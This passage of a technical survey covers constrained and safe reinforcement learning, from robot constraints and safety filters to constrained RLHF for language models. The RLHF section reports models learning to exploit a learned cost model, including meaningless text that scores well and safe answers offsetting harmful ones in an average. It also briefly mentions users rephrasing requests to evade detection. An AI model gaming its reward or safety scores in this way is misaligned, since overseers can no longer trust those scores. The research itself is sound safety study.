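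This is stronger evidence against average limits than Tetteh and Fleming's test of CPO, because the policies that met the average limit here also earned high rewards. About a third of their episodes still exceeded the limit, typically reaching about twice its value. The improvement came from changing the constraint, as adding the budget to the state did not help on its own. Changing the constraint reduced the reward by 18% for agents trained with one budget, but by only 2% for those trained with many.

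In benchmark tests, Moghimi and Ávila Pires' method did at least as well as the methods they compared it with, including Sauté RL, on six speed tasks, and clearly better on sixteen navigation tasks. Some of that advantage may come from other parts of their algorithm, such as a critic that predicts the whole distribution of costs.

Tracking a discounted budget gave much worse results. Dividing the remaining budget by γ at each step enlarges it, so with γ = 0.99 an unused budget grows to about 152 times its original size after 500 steps. The agent must then learn to act across a huge range of budgets, even though the benchmark limits undiscounted cost. Moghimi and Ávila Pires do not analyze the undiscounted version theoretically.

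In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues also penalise only episodes that exceed the limit. They prove that a large enough penalty always produces a policy that meets the average limit, provided some policy can keep the cost of every episode below the limit by some margin. In their example, two routes each earn 8 and cost 5, a third earns 3 and costs 3, and the limit is 4. An ordinary multiplier has to reach 2.5 before the third route becomes the better choice, while a penalty on violating episodes only has to reach 1.

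Jiang and colleagues call an almost-sure limit too conservative in this example because it allows only the low-cost route, for a reward of 3. Their method earns 4, but only because they require the agent to take every route at least 10% of the time. The best policy under the average limit takes the high-cost routes on half of all trips and earns 5.5. A fixed penalty can't single out that policy, for the same reason a fixed multiplier can't.

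They also describe a limit on the average excess as a CVaR constraint, although the average excess is not the average cost of a worst fraction of episodes. However, setting η = d in the formula for CVaR shows that an average excess of β guarantees a CVaR of at most d + β/α. In the last row of the table, the average excess is about 0.094 × 6.4 = 0.6, so the worst 5% of episodes cost at most 25 + 0.6/0.05 = 37 on average.

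A bounded penalty can also help with tasks that never end. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) adds to the state a running total, z, of how far costs have exceeded the limit. The agent loses reward when a function Φ(z) rises and regains it when Φ(z) falls, so its total penalty depends only on the final z. Φ is zero for negative z and linear for large z, which keeps the penalty at each step bounded.

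Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret and total violation over T steps both grow like √T, ignoring logarithms. Earlier efficient algorithms for the same general class of problems had bounds of order T^(2/3). For a million steps, the new bound is 1,000 and the earlier one is 10,000, ignoring constants. The guarantee applies to the costs of a single run, not an average over runs, but low costs at some steps can still offset high costs at others.

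### Limits that hold throughout an episode

If costs can be negative, an almost-sure limit on the total cost of an episode still allows the running total to exceed that limit partway through. Suppose a car with a full 50-litre tank needs 60 litres for a trip and can take on 20 litres at a station along the way. Its net use is 40 litres, which is within the 50-litre limit, but if the station is 55 litres into the trip, the car runs out of fuel before reaching it.

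*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) studies anytime constraints, which require the running total cost to stay within the limit at every step with probability one. If costs are never negative, the total can't fall, so an anytime constraint is equivalent to an almost-sure limit on the undiscounted total.

Their exact method also adds the cost so far to the state. It works forward from the start, listing the combinations of state and cost that the agent can reach using only actions certain to stay within the limit at that step. It then solves an ordinary MDP on those combinations. The running time is proportional to the number of distinct totals, which is small if, for example, costs are whole numbers up to 10. With arbitrary costs, the number of totals can double at every step. For random problems with one state, two actions and 15 steps, the method took about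 a minute.

Finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-complete even with one state and two actions, because the problem includes the knapsack problem as a special case. Randomising makes the knapsack problem easy when the limit is on expected cost, but under an anytime constraint every selection the agent might make has to fit in the knapsack, so randomising can do no better than always choosing the best selection that fits. With two anytime constraints, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard.

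McMahan and Zhu also give a faster approximate method. Like McMahan's 2025 algorithm, it rounds costs and may exceed the limit by a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 10%, it solved problems with 100 steps in about two seconds.

Lowering the limit in advance again prevents any excess, but here even a small reduction may greatly reduce the reward. In the energy example, lowering the allowance from 4 to 3.9 forces the robot to drive slowly on both stretches, and its reward falls from 18 to 12. Under a limit on average use, the same change would lower the reward only from 20 to 19.6. In McMahan and Zhu's random knapsack problems, the loss from lowering the limit was small.

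### Converting one constraint into another

Wachi and colleagues analyse how their seven formulations relate. One formulation can be converted into another if limits can be chosen so that exactly the same policies satisfy both. A formulation is a conservative approximation of another if every policy that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

A limit on the expected undiscounted number of unsafe steps conservatively approximates a chance constraint on ever entering an unsafe state. Requiring total cost to be at most d almost surely is stricter than limiting its mean or CVaR to d, since a policy whose total cost never exceeds d also satisfies both of those limits.

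Wachi and colleagues also convert limits on total cost into limits on each step's cost. An almost-sure limit on the total holds if and only if the cost of every step is at most the remaining budget. For a limit on expected total cost, the expected cost of each step must be at most the expected remaining budget. They conclude that per-step limits are more general than cumulative ones, and suggest that per-step limits are also easier to handle.

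However, a designer cannot set these step limits as fixed numbers in advance, because the remaining budget depends on the costs the agent has already incurred, and its expected value depends on the policy. Suppose a task has two steps, each with a cost of 1 or 3, and the total may be at most 4. The agent may incur 3 and then 1, or 1 and then 3. Fixed limits that allow both orders must be at least 3 for each step, so they also allow a total of 6. Fixed limits of 3 and then 1 keep the total within 4, but they rule out incurring 1 and then 3.

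## Constraints on every visited state

A robot that holds a glass may let go of it only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to show why some rules need a limit on every step. One early release breaks the glass, however careful the robot is the rest of the time. For such rules they define a state-wise constrained MDP, which has the same parts as a CMDP but limits the cost of each step:

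c(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ≤ w for every step t.

If an unsafe step has cost 1 and any other step has cost 0, the limit w is 0. If the cost is the number of degrees by which a motor exceeds its rated temperature, w might be 3.

### Three versions of the constraint

Papers on state-wise safety use the term for at least three different requirements:

- Expected cost: the average cost of each step, over all runs of the policy, is at most w.
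- Almost sure: the cost of each step is at most w with probability one.
- Every feasible state: the policy keeps all later costs within w from every state where some policy could do so.

Suppose a robot slips on 1% of its steps, independently, and each slip costs 1. Its expected cost is 0.01 at every step, so its policy meets a limit of 0.01 on expected cost. But the chance of at least one slip in 100 steps is 63%. The almost-sure version with the same limit rules the policy out because a single slip exceeds the limit.

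The almost-sure version covers only the states that the policy reaches from its usual starting states. If a car always starts at 10 m/s, its policy can be feasible even if it would crash from 20 m/s, and a steep hill could then bring the car to a speed the guarantee doesn't cover. If a crash is unavoidable from even one possible starting state, no policy satisfies the almost-sure version. A constraint on every feasible state excludes that starting state but still covers the others.

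The survey by Zhao and colleagues uses the almost-sure version. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives its problem the same name and describes it as full compliance at every step, but its formula limits only expected costs. Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), the method with a separate multiplier for each starting state, is closest to the third version but limits only the expected total cost from each feasible start.

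### Safe now but doomed

The car in the earlier braking example can slow down by at most 5 m/s². When it is travelling at 20 m/s and is 30 metres from a wall, its cost is still zero, but a crash is already unavoidable, because even with full braking it will hit the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes safe states from feasible ones. The constraint function h(s) is positive if state s breaks the rule and zero or negative otherwise. A policy's feasible set contains the states from which the policy keeps h at or below zero forever. The largest feasible set contains every state from which at least one policy can do so.

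For the car, the largest feasible set is

v² ≤ 10x,

where v is the speed in m/s and x is the distance to the wall in metres. At 30 metres, the highest feasible speed is about 17.3 m/s. A policy that never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² has a smaller feasible set, v² ≤ 5x. From 60 metres at 20 m/s it crashes, although a policy that brakes harder would stop in time.

The largest feasible set is also invariant, which means that from any state in it, some action leads to another state in it. An agent that starts in the set and always chooses such an action never breaks the rule, so it only has to check that its next state is in the set. Well inside the set, the agent can choose actions for their reward, but at the edge the car has to brake fully.

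School physics gives the set for a car and a wall, but most robots have no such formula. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* analysis computes the set by working backward from failures, usually on a grid of states. Ganai and colleagues note that the grid becomes too large in high dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, the car's two-dimensional state needs 10,000 points, and a simple quadrotor's six-dimensional state needs a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, calls finding the largest feasible set the main challenge in this approach.

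### A multiplier for each state

FAC needs no model of the dynamics. After training, its multipliers λ(s) give a rough map of the feasible set. A multiplier near zero indicates a state where the constraint has no effect, a moderate one indicates a state at the edge of the set, and a very large one indicates a state from which no policy can meet the limit. Ma and colleagues treated values above 2 as infinite in their navigation tests.

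They tested FAC on two Safety Gym tasks, with five training runs per method and a limit of 10% on the share of dangerous steps. With γ = 0.99, they converted this into a limit of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 on the expected discounted cost from each starting state. The last column shows how many of 100 test episodes exceeded the 10% limit.

| Task | Method | Average reward | Dangerous steps | Episodes over the limit |
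|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, buttons | FAC | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| | CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
| Car, goals | FAC | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| | CPO | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |

On the car task, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on average but exceeded it in almost half of the test episodes. FAC exceeded it in only 8, but earned 32% less reward. FAC's agents spent about 6% of their steps in danger on average, well below the limit, so some of the improvement may come from lower costs overall instead of from enforcing the limit from each starting state. Giving the other methods a limit of 6% would be a fairer test. Even 6% is far too high for a rule like the one about the glass.

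The guarantee covers the optimal policy and multipliers, not the networks that approximate them, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that training can oscillate. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a network makes the oscillation worse. When the multiplier rises near a hazard, the network also raises it in similar states that are safe. Once the agent learns to avoid the hazard, it collects less data there, and the network may stop producing the high multiplier that is still needed.

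Their remedy is to calculate a target for each state,

max{ λ(s) + ρF(s), 0 },

where F(s) is the predicted future cost and ρ is a positive weight, and to train the network to match it. If λ(s) is 3, F(s) is 0.5 and ρ is 2, the target is 4. They also add a penalty on the square of the violation, which acts on the policy immediately, before the multiplier has caught up. They report more stable training, fewer violations and higher rewards than existing methods.

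The convergence proof assumes exact networks and a future cost that is convex in the policy. The convexity assumption is easy to violate. A car can avoid an obstacle by steering left or right, but averaging those two policies sends it straight into the obstacle.

### Bounding the largest cost so far

State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO) uses a single constraint for the whole episode. Every step is within the limit exactly when the most costly step is, so SCPO adds the largest cost so far, M, to the state. At each step it records only the increase in M:

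D = max{ c − M, 0 }.

If the costs of four steps are 2, 1, 5 and 3, the largest cost so far increases by 2, 0, 3 and 0. These increases add up to 5, the largest cost. A limit on the expected largest cost is therefore a limit on an expected sum, and the agent can learn with an update similar to CPO's.

SCPO's limit on the expected largest cost is stricter than a limit on each step's expected cost, although Zhao and colleagues present it as a rewriting of their per-step limit. For the robot that slips on 1% of its steps, the expected cost of every step is 0.01, while the expected largest cost over 100 steps is 0.63. When costs are 0 or 1, the expected largest cost is the probability of at least one unsafe step, so SCPO's constraint is a chance constraint. With a limit of zero, it becomes an almost-sure constraint.

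SCPO requires episodes of limited length but no model of the dynamics. An exact update keeps the expected largest cost within the limit by adding a safety margin of

2(H + 1) ε √(δ/2)

to the predicted cost. H is the number of steps per episode, and δ and ε are the trust-region size and the largest average cost advantage, as in CPO's bound. With H = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 142ε. If costs are 0 or 1, no policy can meet the constraint with this margin once ε exceeds about 0.007. In the task where Zhao and colleagues measured the bound, however, it was only about 0.001 above the true value, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.05. Early in training, approximation errors made the two overlap.

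The new cost is also hard to learn. Once the worst step of an episode has passed, every later increase is zero, so most of the critic's training targets are zero. SCPO discards enough of these zero targets to balance them with the non-zero ones. In a drone test, this raised the reward and brought the cost close to zero.

Zhao and colleagues compared SCPO with unconstrained TRPO and seven safe RL methods on 14 navigation tasks, with a cost limit of zero. In the main comparisons, SCPO's cost per step fell close to zero without a loss of reward. It came closer than CPO, PCPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, a TRPO version of FAC, and two methods that corrected unsafe actions at each step. With a humanoid robot, SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per episode than several other methods, because it took longer routes around hazards. An operator who counts harm per trip might therefore prefer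 one of those methods. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only in expectation and that violations can still occur after deployment.

### Why a zero limit is hard to learn

If costs are never negative, a limit of zero on expected total cost forbids every unsafe step, so ordinary CMDP methods could in principle enforce this constraint. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, explain that CPO has trouble doing so because early in training it usually can't reach zero cost in one update. It therefore takes recovery steps, which ignore the reward.

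In their example, an agent can enter a state where one action earns a reward and another causes harm. The best policy enters the state and takes the rewarded action. The recovery steps make the agent less likely to enter, and later updates can never make it more likely to enter than it was at the start.

SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves room to improve the reward. For finite MDPs and exact updates, Wagner and colleagues prove that the cost converges to its minimum. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the best available at that cost. The neural-network version has only a local guarantee, and the agent may cause harm during training.

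Multiplier methods can fail in a similar way. Ganai and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward.

### Tracking the worst future violation

Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (RCRL) learns how badly a policy will break the rule at its worst moment:

V_h(s) = max{ h(s), V_h(s′) }.

Here s′ is the next state, and V_h(s) is the largest value of h from s onward. For the car, h could be minus the distance to the wall. If the car is 60 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, full braking stops it with 20 metres to spare, so V_h is −20. A negative value shows how much room is left, whereas a cost of 0 or 1 gives no warning before the crash.

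RCRL maximises reward subject to V_h(s) ≤ 0 from every feasible starting state, again with a network of multipliers. From infeasible starting states, it minimises the worst violation. The designer must supply h, and the formula assumes that each action has one possible outcome. If the starting states cover the largest feasible set, any policy that satisfies the constraint is safe throughout that set. Yu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy under assumptions that include a finite MDP.

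To make learning converge, they use a discounted version:

V_h(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), V_h(s′) }.

Discounting can make a state look feasible even when the policy is certain to crash later and the network has learned the value perfectly. Suppose h is −1 until the crash and 1 from then on. The value k steps before the crash is then 2γᵏ − 1. If γ = 0.99, this is negative for k ≥ 69, so states at least 69 steps before the crash look feasible.

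Yu and colleagues tested RCRL on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a circular path while staying between 0.5 and 1.5 metres above the ground. Parts of the circle lay outside this band, so no policy could follow it exactly without violating the constraint. Over five runs, RCRL learned to avoid all violations and followed the path almost as well as the constraint allowed. A multiplier method with a limit on expected cost earned more reward but often left the band. RCRL also had the lowest violation rate in Safety Gym. It had more violations early in training because it explored the edge of the feasible set.

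RCRL did less well in tests with random outcomes. On a task where a robot presses buttons, Ganai and colleagues found that RCRL earned slightly more reward than their own method, RESPO, but had more than three times as many violations. They point out that V_h gives a weak learning signal. If the worst violation in an episode is 5, removing every violation of 4 leaves V_h at the start of the episode unchanged.

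RESPO instead estimates φ(s), the probability that the policy will ever enter an unsafe state. This is 1 if s is unsafe and otherwise the average of φ over the possible next states. The more likely a safe future is, the more weight RESPO gives to reward over reducing total cost. It needs no model and is again guaranteed to converge to a local optimum. In a speed-limit task with a simulated cheetah, it had no violations and earned the most reward of the safe methods. However, its estimate of φ is also discounted, so it too understates distant danger.

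### Barrier functions

A control barrier function B(s) measures how far a state is from the edge of a safe set, and is negative outside it. The agent may choose only actions that satisfy

B(s′) ≥ (1 − η) B(s),

where η is between 0 and 1. This lets the agent approach the edge but not cross it. A smaller η makes it approach more slowly.

For the car, B can be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, x − v²/10. At 50 metres and 20 m/s, B is 10. With η = 0.1 and steps of 0.1 seconds, B must be at least 9 at the next step. Continuing at the same speed would reduce B to 8, so the car has to brake at about 2.5 m/s². With η = 0.5, the car could keep the same speed for now.

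A safety filter applies such a test to each action the policy selects and replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. If the dynamics are known exactly and a safe action always exists, the car never leaves the safe set, even with an untrained policy. Unlike FAC, SCPO and RCRL, the filter therefore protects the agent during training as well as afterwards.

But the designer must know the dynamics and find a suitable B. If the designer assumes that the brakes can achieve only 2.5 m/s², the filter requires 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s and forbids many harmless states. With an assumed 10 m/s², it requires only 20 metres and accepts the car at 30 metres, which can no longer stop in time. In the quadrotor test, a policy trained with a barrier constraint had no violations but followed the circle badly. It moved only horizontally because its barrier function treated almost any vertical movement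 as unsafe.

The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes several ways to reduce the knowledge a filter needs, each with a weaker guarantee:

- A simulator can test the next step without the designer writing down its equations, but the simulator must be accurate.
- A learned safety critic can estimate the risk of each action, but an error in the critic can let an unsafe action through.
- A Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, can give a high-probability guarantee if those estimates are reliable. One such method needs data from a grid covering the state space, which is impractical in high dimensions.

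Filters can also slow learning. If the policy proposes driving into a wall and the filter brakes instead, the agent may receive a good reward for a bad proposal. Zhao and colleagues warn that this distorted reward makes it harder for the underlying policy to improve.

### Learning a filter inside a model

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, or Dyna-SAuR, learns the filter without known equations, a simulator or a given set of safe states. It needs a definition of failure and some initial data. Eisele and colleagues use the data to train an ensemble of neural networks to predict the next state. Where the networks' predictions differ, the agent treats them as uncertain.

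The filter then learns by trial and error inside this model, where failures are harmless. It receives a reward of 1 for each step that is both safe and certain. If it reaches a failure or an uncertain region, it receives a large penalty and the simulated episode ends. Once the filter passes a test, the agent uses it to collect data in the real environment. The new data make more of the model certain, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

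The filter's output sets a boundary between allowed and forbidden actions. In a task where a cart balances a pole, an action is a force between −1 and 1. An output of 0.75 allows only forces of at least 0.5, while an output of 0.25 allows any force of at least −0.5. A small penalty on the size of the output discourages unnecessary restrictions. Without this penalty, the filter still prevented failures but the agent earned less reward.

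Eisele and colleagues tested the method on the cart, which had to move to a goal near its physical limit, and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. They used ten training runs and compared Dyna-SAuR with three other methods:

- PPO-Lagrangian;
- DH-RL, which learns a filter by interacting with a simulator;
- Infoprop-Dyna, which learns a similar model but has no safety mechanism.

Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than any of them, and at most one per run on the cart task. It earned more reward than the other two safe methods on the cart task and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian with the walker. Infoprop-Dyna earned the most on both tasks. It also learned a model from the same initial data, so the difference in failures is probably due to the filter and not just to more efficient learning.

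The count excludes failures during initial data collection. To compensate, the researchers gave PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL the same number of environment steps before counting their failures. The filter's safety in the real environment depends on the model being accurate wherever it appears certain. With the walker, performance stopped improving early, and Eisele and colleagues conclude that the method has difficulty expanding the certain region in high dimensions. The filter's design also assumes that actions affect the next state linearly.

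### Why safe training needs prior knowledge

Dyna-SAuR's need for initial data reflects a general limitation. In the SCPO paper, Zhao and colleagues write that no method can guarantee hard state-wise safety during training without prior knowledge of the dynamics, and they call this limitation fundamental.

For example, two imaginary cars are rolling toward a wall and must brake immediately. In the first, the left pedal is the brake and the right is the accelerator. In the second, they are swapped. An agent that has never pressed either pedal can't tell the cars apart. Pressing the left pedal crashes the second car, pressing the right crashes the first, and waiting crashes both. So no learning algorithm can be safe in both cars, and choosing at random still gives at least a 50% chance of a crash in one of them.

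Prior knowledge helps by ruling out one of the cars. It can be an equation, a simulator, recorded data or a policy that is already safe. A limit on how quickly the dynamics can change also helps once the agent has a safe starting point. Suppose a 1% change in brake pressure changes the stopping distance by at most 1 metre, and the car has already stopped with 5 metres to spare. It can then safely try any pressure within 5% of the one it used, and use the result to decide how much further to go. The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes a 2017 method by Felix Berkenkamp and others that expands a safe region in a similar way. The method improved a neural-network policy for a simulated pendulum without ever letting it fall.

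Zhao and colleagues conclude that stronger guarantees require stronger assumptions, which are harder to meet for complicated machines such as humanoid robots. If the agent can train in a simulator where failures do no damage, a method that is safe only after training may be enough.

### Noise and excessive caution

Knowing the dynamics is still not enough to guarantee safety if random disturbances can be arbitrarily large. Engineers often model noise with a bell curve, which gives even an enormous gust of wind a positive probability. Suppose every action leaves at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure at each step. The agent then has at most about a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 100,000. No policy is safe forever from any state, so the strict feasible set is empty.

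For this reason, Ganai and colleagues use the probability φ(s) instead of a yes-or-no definition of feasibility. Eisele and colleagues require only that the agent can avoid failure for a limited number of steps with high probability. They state that unbounded noise rules out guarantees over an infinite horizon.

With a limited horizon, a doomed state can again count as safe. The car 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s can avoid a crash for two seconds, so it counts as safe under a one-second horizon. The horizon has to be long enough to include the consequences of a bad action, which for a car means at least its stopping time.

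If the designer can bound the noise, a permanent guarantee is possible again. Suppose the brakes always achieve between 4 and 5 m/s², depending on the road surface. A filter that assumes 4 m/s² requires 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, while one that assumes 5 m/s² requires 40. The extra 10 metres are unnecessary on a good road, and a wider range of possible surfaces would require a larger margin. If the filter assumes 1 m/s² to allow for ice, it requires 200 metres, and the car may be unable to drive in a city.

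## Average constraints in the training of language models

Developers shape a chatbot's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, turned this procedure into a CMDP. The prompt x is the state, the answer y is the action, and the episode ends after one answer. One network scores helpfulness, R(x, y), and another scores harm, C(x, y). The language model is the policy, and the problem is to

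maximise E[ R(x, y) ] subject to E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ d,

where the averages run over prompts and over the model's random choice of answer. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) instead treats each token (a word or part of a word) as an action. In Safe RLHF both scores arrive with the last token, so the constraint is the same either way.

### Safe RLHF

A single preference label combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful, but a refusal is less harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore collected separate labels. Annotators first marked each answer safe or harmful, and could mark it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators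 agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

The cost model learns from both kinds of safety label. The rankings teach it to give the more harmful of two answers a higher cost. The safe and harmful labels fix the zero point, because training also fits the formula

P(harmful label) = 1 / (1 + e^(−C)).

A cost of 0 then means a 50% chance that an annotator would call the answer harmful, a cost of 3 means 95%, and a cost of −3 means 5%. These percentages are approximate because the model is also trained to fit the rankings.

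Dai and colleagues originally wanted C ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt. They considered this hard to guarantee with RL, so they limited the average instead. Their multiplier follows the usual rule on a logarithmic scale, which keeps it positive:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ (average cost − d),

where α is the step size and the average cost is a moving average over recent answers.

Researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, in three rounds with limits of 0, −3 and −3. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that annotators called harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also found the final model more helpful than the original.

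The new prompts and labels probably account for some of this improvement. A more direct test compared the multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. In GPT-4's evaluations, none of them balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well. But the training objective also penalises drift from the original model, so each weight has a single best policy, unlike in the delivery robot's problem. With the same drift penalty, a fixed weight equal to the optimal multiplier would therefore have the same best policy. The seven weights may have missed this value, which the multiplier method searches for automatically.

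### Offsetting across prompts

A collision count is never negative, so a safe trip can at best add nothing to the total. In Safe RLHF, a safe answer has a negative cost, which can cancel the positive cost of a harmful one. Suppose a model answers ten prompts as follows:

| Prompts | Number | Cost of each answer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 6 | −4 | −24 |
| Dangerous requests, refused | 2 | −8 | −16 |
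| Dangerous requests, answered | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| All | 10 | | −20 |

The average cost is −2, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though it gives harmful answers to two prompts in ten. It fails a limit of −3, but it can meet that limit with both harmful answers unchanged if the six everyday answers become more cautious. If each of those six costs −6, the total falls to −32 and the average to −3.2.

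By the formula above, the extra caution lowers the chance of a harmful label from 1.8% to 0.2% for each everyday answer, which reduces the expected number of harmful answers by about 0.09. It also lowers the total cost by 12. Two other answers could then each rise in cost from −3 to 3, which would bring the total cost back to where it was but add about 1.8 expected harmful answers. The average cost can therefore stay the same while the expected number of harmful answers rises.

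Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this effect "safety compensation". They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with a limit of zero on the average cost, using five random seeds for each of three sets of prompts. Late in training, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 still had a positive cost.

### Penalising each violation

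Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces negative costs with zero before averaging. The language model maximises

E[ R(x, y) − λ [ C(x, y) ]₊ ],

again with a penalty for drift. In the ten-prompt example, the average of [C]₊ is 2, and more cautious everyday answers do not reduce it. The weight λ rises after every batch that contains a violation and never falls, up to a cap. In practice, RePO trains on the safe answers in a batch for helpfulness alone and applies the penalty only to the unsafe ones.

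Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, two methods that limit average cost. SACPO, introduced in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), trains directly on preference data for one goal and then the other. They scored safety with the cost model and GPT-4, using mostly different prompts for each.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4) | Change in helpfulness score |
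|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% | −0.71 |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 81% | 60% | −0.19 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 42% | 22% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% | −1.20 |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 54% | 25% | +2.90 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% | +0.16 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost almost 7 below its limit, yet the same cost model rated 23% of its answers unsafe. This is clear evidence that safe answers offset unsafe ones in the average. The evidence that RePO's rule is the better remedy is weaker, because RePO also reached a lower average cost, and a stricter limit on the average might have achieved part of the gain. The Alpaca models are easier to compare because their average costs are similar. Among these, 4% of answers were unsafe with RePO, compared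 with 9% with Safe RLHF.

RePO does not guarantee that every answer is safe, because λ is capped and a sufficiently helpful answer can still outweigh its penalty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) enforces its constraint with a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier. A fixed penalty would still let safe answers offset harmful ones if it applied to the average cost.

### High-confidence and almost-sure versions

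Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness, which is that the training data give only an estimate of the average cost. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the model under a pessimistic version of the limit and then tests it on separate prompts. It returns the model only if a statistical upper bound on the average cost is within the limit. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

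The guarantee still concerns an average. Suppose a model answers 4,000 test prompts in the same proportions as in the ten-prompt example. Its average cost is −2 with a standard deviation of about 6.2, so the 90% upper bound is

−2 + 1.28 × 6.2 / √4,000 ≈ −1.87.

The model passes with a limit of 0, although it gives 800 harmful answers. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail when people rephrase requests to evade detection.

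In 30 trials with an allowed failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. That result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%. In a single trial at each of five limits, Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest and HC-RLHF met all five.

Other methods constrain more than the mean. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) applies chance constraints to fine-tuning. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's whole distribution of costs with a reference model's. At every cost level, the share of the model's answers above that level must be no larger than the reference model's share. If the reference model gives harmful answers to one prompt in ten, the model in the example fails this test, however safe its other answers are. However, the test is only as strict as the reference model is safe.

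In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) leave the language model unchanged and control how it writes each answer. Their system, InferenceGuard, applies Sauté RL's remaining-budget method to text by generating several possible continuations and rejecting those that it predicts will exceed the budget. As with Sauté RL, only an ideal version is certain to stay within the budget. In tests with a budget of 10, the actual system kept 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's answers within it, and 100% of those from the final Safe RLHF model. Ji and colleagues leave deliberate attempts to bypass the safeguards to future work.

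*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but builds on the average constraint.

### What the cost model measures

The cost of a language model's answer is another network's prediction of a human judgement, whereas a simulator can count collisions exactly. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as safe or harmful. Its accuracy fell to about 85% in the next two rounds, after researchers had added harder prompts.

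Training makes these errors more serious because the language model learns to produce whatever the cost model scores as safe. Peng and colleagues rescaled the reward and cost terms in training partly to stop the language model from writing meaningless text that scored well. In their Alpaca results, the cost model rated Safe RLHF as safer than SACPO, but GPT-4 rated it as less safe. Safe RLHF trains against a cost model and SACPO does not, so the model trained with Safe RLHF may have learned to exploit the scores. The different test prompts could also explain the reversal, which did not occur with Llama.

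The zero point is a convention that comes from the labels. Dai and colleagues' 14 categories include controversial topics and politics, and a shorter list would make some positive costs negative. HC-RLHF's cost model trains only on comparisons, which don't determine a zero point. Adding 5 to every cost would leave each comparison unchanged, but it would raise the average in the ten-prompt example from −2 to 3 and make a feasible model infeasible. A limit of −3 has a meaning only for a particular cost model, unlike a limit of four collisions per hundred trips, which means the same thing for any robot.

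### Constraints in current training algorithms

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. It samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A multiplier added to the score before this normalization can end up having no effect.

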